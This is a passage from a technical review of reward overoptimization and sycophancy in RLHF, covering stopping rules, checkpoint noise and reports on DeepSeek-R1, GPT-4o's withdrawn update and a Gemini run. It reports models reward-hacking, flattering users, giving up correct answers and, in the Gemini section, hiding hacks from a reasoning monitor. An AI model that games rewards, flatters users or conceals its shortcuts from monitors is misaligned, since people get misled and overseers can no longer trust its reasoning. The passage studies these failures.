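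Miao and colleagues then used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B against a standard reward model. GPT-4 compared the resulting policy's responses with those of the initial model on a set of general instructions and a set of requests for help. The early-stopped policy had a substantially higher win rate than the policy from the full run. It also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty. The researchers attribute this to the penalty restricting what the policy could learn.

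This result is encouraging, but it does not show how much the detector contributed. The researchers do not state what MOP value ended the run, and they do not describe a comparison with stopping at a fixed step, so any reasonable earlier checkpoint might have done as well. A developer who trains against a standard reward model would also need InfoRM as a second reward model to monitor the run, because outliers in a standard model's latent space did not reliably indicate reward hacking.

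MOP is also poorly suited to detecting some side effects, because it measures whether individual responses fall outside the initial policy's usual range. If the initial policy already wrote many long responses or often agreed with the user, such responses would not be outliers, and MOP might not change as they became more common. Loss of diversity could even lower MOP, since a policy that always gave a typical answer would produce no outliers. GPT-4's labels did not cover sycophancy or diversity, so the experiments do not test either.

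Miao and colleagues did track length, and found that Llama2-7B policies trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model. Adding a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance shortened the answers further. Both improvements came from changing the reward rather than from stopping the run early.

### Two consecutive falls in an evaluation score

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler rule for cloud platforms where many customers' training runs share processors. The platform evaluates each run at intervals, for example with a benchmark or a win rate on held-out prompts. If the score falls at two evaluations in a row, the platform ends the run, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another job.

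The researchers tested the rule on simulated training curves and trained no language models. Each simulation had 200 jobs. 80% of these were RLHF runs, which were evaluated after every 15% of the run. The researchers programmed 60% of the RLHF runs to overoptimize, with scores that peaked 55% to 75% of the way through and then declined. In the other RLHF runs, which they called "healthy", the underlying score rose until the end, with some noise in the measurements.

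The comparison covers EvalStop and two other stopping rules. A loss-plateau rule stops a run when its training loss improves by less than 2% over three checkpoints. A fixed-progress rule stops every RLHF run either 50% or 65% of the way through, and both settings gave the same detection figures. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were overoptimizing runs, and recall is the share of overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped. The false-positive rate is the share of all other jobs that the rule stopped.

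| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed progress | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The false-positive rates understate how often the two alternatives stop healthy RLHF runs, because the rates also cover other kinds of training. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the fixed-progress rule has a rate of 100%, since it stops every run by design. The rate is about 38% for the loss-plateau rule and 2% for EvalStop.

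EvalStop's advantage is partly built into the simulation. The researchers made training loss level off at similar times in healthy and overoptimizing runs, so the loss-plateau rule could barely distinguish them, but the evaluation score followed exactly the pattern that EvalStop detects.

Real scores may also level off without falling, which never happened in the simulated healthy runs. If the true score is flat and the measurements differ only by independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. The chance of seeing two falls in a row within six evaluations is about 52%. Stopping such a run does little harm, since further training was not improving the score, but the rule's false-alarm rate would be far higher than the table shows.

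In the simulations, precision fell from 100% to 91% and recall from 100% to 89% as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.05. At 0.12, precision was 81% and recall was 70%. Evaluating after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, compared with 10% at the default interval of 15% and less than 1% at an interval of 30%. With widely spaced evaluations, a run is nearly over before two falls in its score can be recorded. Requiring three falls instead of two cut the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, and requiring four cut it to 2.

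Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on records of real training runs. Even with real data, the rule could be no more reliable than its evaluation score. For example, a rule based on the evaluator that favoured Eisenstein and colleagues' doubled-length summaries would probably have let training continue.

### One run with four stopping points

The table below shows an invented run with five checkpoints. The held-out reward comes from a reward model not used in training, and a higher diversity score means more varied answers.

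| Checkpoint | Held-out reward | Mean length, tokens | Sycophancy rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00 | 200 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 220 | 13% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 250 | 17% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 290 | 22% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 340 | 28% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 400 | 35% | 0.45 |

Held-out reward is highest at checkpoint 4, and diversity is highest at checkpoint 2. If the developer wants answers to average no more than 300 tokens, checkpoint 3 is the last one that qualifies. Sycophancy is lowest before training and, among the trained policies, lowest at checkpoint 1.

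Checkpoint 4 has almost three times the original sycophancy rate, but choosing checkpoint 1 to avoid this gives up 60% of the gain in reward. Early stopping cannot combine the reward of checkpoint 4 with the sycophancy of checkpoint 1, because it can only select a policy that the run has already produced. Getting both would require a different run, with a different reward or an added constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues gave each reward component its own proxy point for a similar reason.

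The sycophancy column also has no peak at which to stop, because sycophancy gets worse at every checkpoint. A rule that stops after two consecutive deteriorations would stop at checkpoint 2 and return the untrained model. By the covariance identity, this kind of drift can begin with the first step, so it doesn't require the reward model to fail later in the run.

The developer therefore has to set a limit instead of waiting for a turning point. A limit of 20% would select checkpoint 2, which is still 7 percentage points more sycophantic than the starting policy. The right limit depends on how much sycophancy the developer will accept in exchange for better answers, not on any feature of the curve.

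Stopping early can still improve that trade-off. From the start to checkpoint 1, sycophancy rises by 3 percentage points and reward by 0.40. From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4, sycophancy rises by 6 points and reward by only 0.10. When reward gains shrink while a side effect keeps growing, the last part of a run adds the most side effect per unit of reward, and a developer can avoid it without knowing exactly where quality peaks.

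### Choosing the best of many noisy checkpoints

The table treats each measurement as exact, but real evaluations use a limited number of prompts. Suppose a developer estimates each checkpoint's win rate against the initial model from 200 prompts, with no ties. If the true win rate is near 50%, each estimate has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

If several checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the one with the highest measured score will usually be the one with the largest upward error. The table shows how much that score overstates the checkpoint's true win rate on average, calculated from the expected maximum of normally distributed errors.

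| Checkpoints compared | Overstatement, 200 prompts | Overstatement, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |

If the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate is chosen from 20, each evaluated on 200 prompts, a run that made no progress would appear to have produced a policy with a win rate of almost 57%. Afrin and Shihab's bound describes the same effect for best-of-n sampling, where the choice is among responses instead of checkpoints. Evaluating more often helped EvalStop detect a decline sooner, but it also increases the risk of choosing a checkpoint that scored highest by chance.

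Reusing the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the overstatement, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores together and does not affect which checkpoint scores highest. If the errors in the checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement shrinks by a factor of √0.5, from 6.6 points to 4.7 for 20 checkpoints. It also shrinks when some checkpoints are clearly worse than others, since those have little chance of scoring highest.

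Measurement noise can change which checkpoint the developer chooses, as well as the reported score. Suppose the held-out rewards in the invented run are the true values, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.1. Checkpoint 5 would then score higher than checkpoint 4 about 36% of the time. Choosing checkpoint 5 would lower the true reward by only 0.05, but it would raise the sycophancy rate from 28% to 35% and lengthen the average answer by 60 tokens. When the reward curve is flat near its peak, small errors in measured quality can lead to large differences in side effects. A developer who cannot distinguish two checkpoints on quality therefore has good reason to choose the earlier one.

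Zhang and colleagues report how well EvalStop detected overoptimization, but not the true quality of the checkpoints it kept. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts would give an unbiased estimate of its score, as long as the developer does not use the result to choose again. New prompts would not correct a bias in the evaluator, such as a tendency to score long answers too highly.

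## Three production models: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 4 Argon

DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google have each reported a training decision or measurement relevant to early stopping. Their models are much larger than those in most of the experiments above, but the evidence is weaker because none of the companies reported a controlled comparison of several stopping points.

### 400 steps of preference reward in DeepSeek-R1

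*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek began with supervised training on a few thousand examples, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It then did more supervised training, on about 800,000 examples, and a final reinforcement-learning stage of 1,700 steps.

For most of that last stage, the rewards came from fixed rules. For instance, a maths answer had to match the known solution, and a program had to pass its tests. The researchers added general instructions and learned reward models only for the final 400 steps, just under a quarter of the stage, because they had found that more steps on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

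Guo and colleagues support the limit of 400 with a single training curve, in which the policy's performance on problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, fell as the reward from their helpfulness model rose. They attribute the fall to systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. They present the limit as a lesson from such runs and give no formal rule for choosing 400, such as a maximum acceptable fall in the coding score. Their decision is a form of early stopping informed by a secondary metric, but another team could not reproduce it from the description.

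A coding score is a good check on a learned reward because programs are graded by running test cases, so a bias in the reward model cannot inflate it. But it only reveals damage to programming ability. A policy could become more flattering toward people who ask for advice, or give them more uniform answers, without writing worse code.

The KL penalty probably did little to limit the preference phase. Its coefficient was 0.001 in the first reinforcement-learning stage, and the second stage kept most of the first one's settings. The first stage also replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured drift only since the last replacement. In the formula for the optimal policy, training to convergence multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), apart from the normalizing constant. If the result becomes the new reference and training converges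 again on the same reward, the total factor is exp(2r/β). Each replacement therefore allows more optimization, which leaves the number of training steps as the main limit.

The benchmark results show what the whole final stage achieved:

| Benchmark | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 75.6% | 92.3% |
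| CodeForces rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024, a maths competition | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese SimpleQA, short factual questions | 66.9% | 63.7% |

The released model was better at contest programming than the version before this stage, so the preference phase did not cancel out the stage's gains. It may still have reduced them, since the CodeForces rating could have been higher after the 1,300 steps of rule-based training that came first than in the released model.

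The two large gains in chat quality also need careful interpretation. The researchers trained the helpfulness reward model on preferences from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of human labellers, and they prompted it in Arena-Hard's format. GPT-4 Turbo, also a language model, judged the benchmark, and the two models may favour similar answers. Votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, are a more independent check. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place there after the ranking was adjusted for style, including length and formatting.

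Unlike most of the experiments above, Guo and colleagues guarded against length growth by making sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the 66,000 pairs that trained the helpfulness model. This removes the most direct source of a length bonus but cannot rule one out. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, yet training still made lists much more common.

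Length can also grow without a reward model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model, trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone. Its reasoning grew steadily longer, presumably because longer reasoning reached the right answer more often, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Some of the extra length is still waste, since the researchers report that DeepSeek-R1 reasons too much about simple questions.

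The two step counts reflect how far DeepSeek trusted each kind of reward. For tasks without a reliable reward, Guo and colleagues relied on supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They consider longer training on such tasks an open problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had much wider evaluations for GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but still released a version that it withdrew within days. The rollout began on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

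OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as overly flattering or agreeable and attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This description is broader than Shapira and colleagues' definition of sycophancy, which covers only the endorsement of false beliefs.

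According to the second post, OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It also included changes to the handling of memory and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new signal probably added to the sycophancy.

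The covariance identity shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose the covariance between sycophancy and the main reward is −0.04, so training on this reward alone makes the model less sycophantic. Two new signals each have a covariance with sycophancy of +0.06 and a weight of 0.4 in the reward. Adding either one gives a drift of −0.04 + 0.024 = −0.016, so sycophancy still falls, but more slowly. Adding both gives −0.04 + 0.048 = +0.008, so sycophancy rises. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI names only one new reward signal, but it usually tests many adjustments independently before combining them into one model, so this kind of failure is possible.

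OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before the launch. The results were as follows:

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including most tests of behaviour |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style |
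| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the launch process. The testers did not explicitly name sycophancy. The company had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

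The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it shared a source of error with the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises both the training reward and the test result. Coste and colleagues' gold-model test has a similar weakness. More users would have made the A/B test more precise without removing the bias.

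### Why an untracked metric cannot guide the decision

The outcome of a stopping rule or launch review depends only on what was measured, so two models with identical measurements get the same decision, however much they differ in other ways.

In the previous section's invented run, a developer who had not measured sycophancy would pick checkpoint 4 for its held-out reward without knowing how sycophantic it was. A length limit would lead to a less sycophantic checkpoint, but only because length and sycophancy rise together in that run. If sycophantic answers were short, the same limit could lead to a more sycophantic checkpoint.

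For GPT-4o, some of the measurements probably moved in the wrong direction. User approval was the metric most closely tied to flattery, and it was treated as a reason to launch.

Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a sycophancy rate for the update or the version it replaced, so the size of the change in sycophancy is unknown. The posts also do not establish how much each training change contributed, which would require retraining the model without that change.

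After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Until then, the evaluations that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. OpenAI also planned to add an early testing phase that users could opt into and to give hands-on testing more weight.

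These commitments resemble a constraint, but they apply when OpenAI chooses which model to release. OpenAI published no thresholds for them. Its description of the review starts once it has a candidate model and doesn't say which measurements it uses to select a checkpoint within a training run. Allowing testers' impressions to block a launch may be the most useful of the changes, because a person can notice a problem that no one has written a test for. But impressions are inconsistent, so a company that acts on all of them will hold back some good models.

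### Training on the written reasoning

Even when developers track the right behaviour, training can distort the measurement. Google found this problem when it analysed an existing run to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. The behaviour was reward hacking, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the task.

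*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they do not describe Argon itself. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

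Taking the 26% increase as a rough guide to the number of hacks, these figures imply the following changes for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the reasoning mentioned fell by only about 10%. The terminology fell much more, by 61%, so the model probably also used fewer such terms when it did mention a hack. A developer who relied on the word count would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. Google could detect the increase because it also measured hacking from the solutions.

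The formula for the optimal policy helps explain the pattern. Suppose training on the reasoning acted as a penalty of λ on mentions of hacking. If a hack earns the same task reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, the penalty multiplies the odds of a silent hack over an open one by exp(λ/β). In Google's run these odds rose from 0.13 to 0.57, a factor of about 4.5, which corresponds to λ/β of about 1.5. Only the task reward, not the penalty, changes the odds of a silent hack over an honest solution, and it raises them whenever the hack scores better.

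By the same formula, the penalty alone would have reduced total hacking, because honest solutions would have gained some of the probability that open hacks lost. If a fifth of all solutions had been hacks at the start, a penalty of this size would have cut that share to about 7%. The total rose instead, so something else in training must have favoured hacking, most likely the task reward. If so, the penalty held back open hacks and the increase came from silent ones, which resembles the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

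In a similar run where Google hid the written reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, which supports the view that training on the reasoning caused the change in wording. This comparison covers only what the model wrote about its hacks, so it does not show that training on the reasoning caused the 26% increase in features associated with hacking.

### Watching a metric and training on it

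Written reasoning was fairly good evidence of hacking at the start of Google's run, but it became less reliable. A monitor that caught every mention of a hack would have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end.

Training on a side-effect metric is sometimes worthwhile. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read, so Guo and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1 for the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency stayed stable with this reward but gradually deteriorated without it. The reward left maths performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse.

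The language reward worked because words in the wrong language were themselves the problem the researchers wanted to fix. A sentence that mentions a shortcut is only evidence of one, and a model can stop mentioning a shortcut but still take it. Most measures of sycophancy fall between these two cases. A judge that flags explicit agreement with false claims measures part of the problem directly, but a policy trained against that judge could learn to avoid the subject or imply agreement.

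Using a metric only to choose among finished checkpoints carries less of this risk than putting it in the reward, because a reward term acts on every update and can make a rare behaviour common. The difference shrinks if a team keeps adjusting its training until the metric looks good. The fixes planned in OpenAI's first post included training the model away from sycophancy and broadening evaluations. If the same sycophancy judge were used for both, a good score would be weaker evidence of improvement than a good score from a judge not used in training.

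Written reasoning may also become unreliable more easily in some models than in others. Cheng reports that Gemini models have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most of any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark that measures this control did not yet exist.

Anthropic has also trained on written reasoning, repeatedly and by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research argues that these incidents obscure how well aligned Anthropic's current models are. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for written reasoning.) Redwood notes that Anthropic's own risk report relies little on reading this text. If a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training a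 later model, the later model could partly inherit the habit of leaving things out.

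## Sycophancy under rising optimization pressure

OpenAI published no sycophancy rates for the GPT-4o update it withdrew, so the evidence on how sycophancy changes with optimization pressure comes from theory and from smaller models. Shapira and colleagues explain how a bias in labellers' choices becomes a bias in the reward, and when training amplifies it.

### From labellers' choices to a reward gap

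When a user states a false belief in a prompt, some responses endorse the belief and others correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsement and a correction can show which kind labellers prefer.

If labellers choose the endorsement with probability P, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that its score is log(P/(1 − P)) higher than the correction's. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and choices that fit the formula,

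reward gap = average of log(P/(1 − P)) over mixed pairs

The reward gap is the average score of endorsements minus the average score of corrections. If the endorsement wins 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is 0.41 points.

Endorsements can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 80% of endorsements beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 20% are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. Endorsements then win 56% of the comparisons, but their average reward minus that of corrections is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60, or −0.24. How often labellers chose agreement is therefore not enough to predict the reward model's bias.

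Labellers might favour an endorsement because it feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they do not test this.

In real comparison data, the preference for agreement is fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected responses were in three datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from prompts where the user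 was right.

The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model could learn to score agreement highly from cases where the user is right, and then do the same when the user is wrong. They did not test this by training reward models on the three datasets.

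### When pressure amplifies the gap

Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's endorsements, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. The formula for the optimal policy implies that training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by m₁/m₀, so sycophancy on the prompt rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

The sign of the reward gap determines which average is larger only under weak pressure, because the highest scores dominate both averages as pressure rises. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every endorsement scores 1, most corrections score 0 and a few corrections score much higher. In the table, 5% of corrections score 4, and the reference policy endorses the belief half the time. Corrections therefore score 0.2 on average, so the reward gap is 0.8 in favour of endorsement.

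| Pressure 1/β | Share of endorsements | Penalty needed to hold the share at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 0.25 | 54% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 52% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 42% | None |
| 1.5 | 18% | None |

Sycophancy rises at first, then falls as the policy finds the few excellent corrections. Stopping at 0.5 leaves the policy more sycophantic than not training it at all or continuing to 1.

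### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common reward gaps are by scoring responses with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts were mostly factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, or conversations in which the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

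Endorsements earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. Because the two sets of responses came from different instructions, part of the difference in reward may reflect tone rather than agreement. The researchers did not control for length either.

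The researchers then ran best-of-n with a different language model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward gap favoured endorsement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. The gap measured on one model's responses therefore predicted the direction of drift in another's, so a developer can check for likely sycophancy before training starts. A PPO-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the supervised version, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers used existing versions of both and could not vary the optimization pressure.

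### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also ask how to stop this amplification while changing as little else as possible. They look for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from π*, the policy that ordinary training produces, among those that endorse the false belief no more often than the reference policy.

The divergence has two parts. The first depends on how the policy divides probability between endorsements and corrections, and the second on how it divides probability among the responses of each kind. The second part is zero if the relative probabilities within each kind stay as they are in π*. Only the odds of an endorsement then have to change, and the smallest sufficient change returns them to their original value.

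Training multiplied those odds by m₁/m₀. Subtracting λ from the reward of every endorsement multiplies them by exp(−λ/β). The two factors cancel when

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed and λ is zero. The last column of the table above gives λ for each level of optimization pressure. In that example, a penalty tuned early in the run would be too strong later.

Before applying the correction, the developer must have a detector that recognises endorsement and know which prompts contain a false belief, since a penalty on all agreement would also punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. The developer must also estimate m₁ and m₀ for each prompt, which would be very expensive.

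To avoid the third requirement, Shapira and colleagues propose one penalty for all prompts with a false belief, set so that average sycophancy does not rise. Moskovitz and colleagues used this kind of constraint, and an adaptive multiplier could find the penalty during training. But sycophancy can rise on some prompts without raising the average if it falls on others. Suppose the reference policy endorses false beliefs 20% of the time on every prompt, and training raises this to 40% on 35% of prompts and lowers it to 8% on the rest. The average falls to 19%, so the constraint never takes effect, even though sycophancy has doubled on 35% of prompts.

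Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. They also warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Forty runs with different grading instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked sycophancy while training Llama 3.2 3B by GRPO, with a language-model judge supplying the reward. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one run used a grading rubric that emphasized the value and another used a rubric that suppressed it. The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views.

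The evaluation used about 3,300 prompts to measure how often the model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. The table shows the average difference between the emphasized and suppressed runs.

| Training step | Difference in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

At the end, the emphasized runs averaged 39.9% and the suppressed runs 36.9%, while a run with a neutral judge had 37.9%. About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from more sycophancy in the emphasized runs, and the rest from less in the suppressed runs. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points.

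The difference grew by about 0.25 to 0.3 points per 100 steps throughout, so there is no obvious step at which to stop. Stopping at step 500 would have avoided 44% of the final difference. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on how much the answers improved in the second half of the run.

These figures show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how common it is. The researchers picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

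### Thirteen checkpoints from five model families

Another way to look for a stopping point is to compare the checkpoints that open-model developers release after each training stage. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins.

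Before any preference training, every base model shifted toward a wrong answer when someone in the prompt endorsed it, and shifted more when that person was a professor than when they were an unreliable stranger. This limits what Shapira and colleagues' correction can achieve, because it holds sycophancy at the reference policy's level, which includes whatever the model picked up in pretraining.

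Models began giving way in conversation later. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every later checkpoint abandoned them more often than its base model did. The effect was stronger when the user named a wrong alternative. Post-trained models adopted that alternative in 61% to 100% of cases when the user named it in reply to their correct answer, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

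The best stage at which to stop training to limit sycophancy differs between the two lineages that have a checkpoint for each stage. In Tülu-3, sycophancy was highest after supervised training, and the next stage, direct preference optimization, reduced it. In OLMo-2, sycophancy increased at every stage. A developer who skipped preference training to avoid sycophancy would have kept the most sycophantic Tülu-3 checkpoint. The stages also differ in their data and methods, so the changes between them can't be attributed to rising optimization pressure alone.

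Yao and colleagues' measurements also show how a monitored sycophancy rate can mislead. The measurements separate a model's lead, which is how strongly it prefers its own answer, from the push, which is how far a user's claim reduces that lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1.5 and the claim has a push of 2, so the model changes its answer. If training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 4, the model keeps its answer even though the claim moves it twice as far. A stopping rule that counted changed answers would record an improvement.

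Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about 2 to 20, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The larger lead also makes it harder for users who are right to change a model's wrong answer. These results come from single-letter answers, mainly by models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and may not apply to models that reason before answering.

### What an ensemble could remove

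The ensemble experiments described above did not measure sycophancy, so an ensemble's likely effect on it has to be inferred from reward gaps. The three reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement on similar shares of prompts. The likely effect depends heavily on how far those prompts overlapped, which the paper does not report.

Suppose each of three reward models scores endorsement one point above correction on 35% of prompts and one point below it on the rest. The higher-scoring response always gets 0.5 and the other −0.5. The table shows the share of prompts on which the combined reward is still higher for endorsement.

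| Rule | All members err on the same prompts | Members err independently |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 35% | 28% |
| Variance penalty | 35% | 28% |
| Worst case | 35% | 4% |

No rule for combining the reward models' scores helps if the models share the same errors. Averaging helps little even when the errors are independent, because two of the three models are often wrong together by chance. The variance penalty doesn't improve on averaging, since the models' scores vary by the same amount for both responses.

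The worst-case rule does much better on independent errors, but the share of prompts on which the ensemble scores correction higher falls from 65% to 27%. Whenever the members disagree, both responses get the same lowest score, which results in a tie.

Real reward models probably fall between the two columns. Models trained on the same comparisons inherit the same labellers' biases, which would put them near the first column. The three datasets treat false moral claims very differently, so training each ensemble member on comparisons from different people may be a better way to make the members disagree than changing the random seed.

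### Removing agreement from a reward model

A developer could instead try to remove the preference for agreement from the reward model itself. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) began by measuring this preference in five reward models, using only questions that each model judged correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored agreement between 24% and 63% of the time. The two models with rates of 24% and 58% both favored agreement at least 96% of the time when the suggestion was correct, so the choice of reward model can greatly affect how often agreement with a wrong answer is rewarded.

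To remove the bias, the researchers averaged each reward model's internal activations separately over responses that agreed with a user's suggestion and responses that disagreed. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in activation space. They subtracted every activation's component along this direction before the model computed its score.

The table shows results on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. "Wrong agreement" means the reward model agrees with a mistaken user when it would otherwise have been right. "Helpful agreement" means the reward model agrees with a correct user when it would otherwise have been wrong.

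| Reward model | Wrong agreement, before and after | Helpful agreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 69%, 65% | 41%, 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 55%, 30% | 66%, 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 37%, 16% | 57%, 17% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 55%, 52% | 78%, 20% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31%, 18% | 36%, 16% |

The three Skywork models became much less likely to agree with a mistaken user, while the other two barely improved. All five also became less likely to accept a helpful suggestion. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost most of its agreement with helpful suggestions, but its agreement with mistaken users hardly fell. Across four benchmarks, agreement with mistaken users fell significantly in 12 of 20 tests and rose significantly in one, while agreement with helpful suggestions fell significantly in 17.

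The reason seems to be that the reward models represent agreement with a wrong user in much the same way as agreement with a right one. A simple classifier trained on their activations could barely tell the two apart, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier for length scored between 0.84 and 1, and removing one direction from the activations took away most of the length signal.

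This is Shapira and colleagues' second requirement in practice. A correction that does not distinguish users who are wrong from users who are right will lower the reward for agreeing with either. Fein and colleagues tested the sycophancy correction only on reward models, so its effect on a trained policy is unknown.

### A rubric with an explicit penalty

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, penalized sycophancy without first deciding whether the user is right. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 behaviours and used 89 of them. A language model scores each response on every behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

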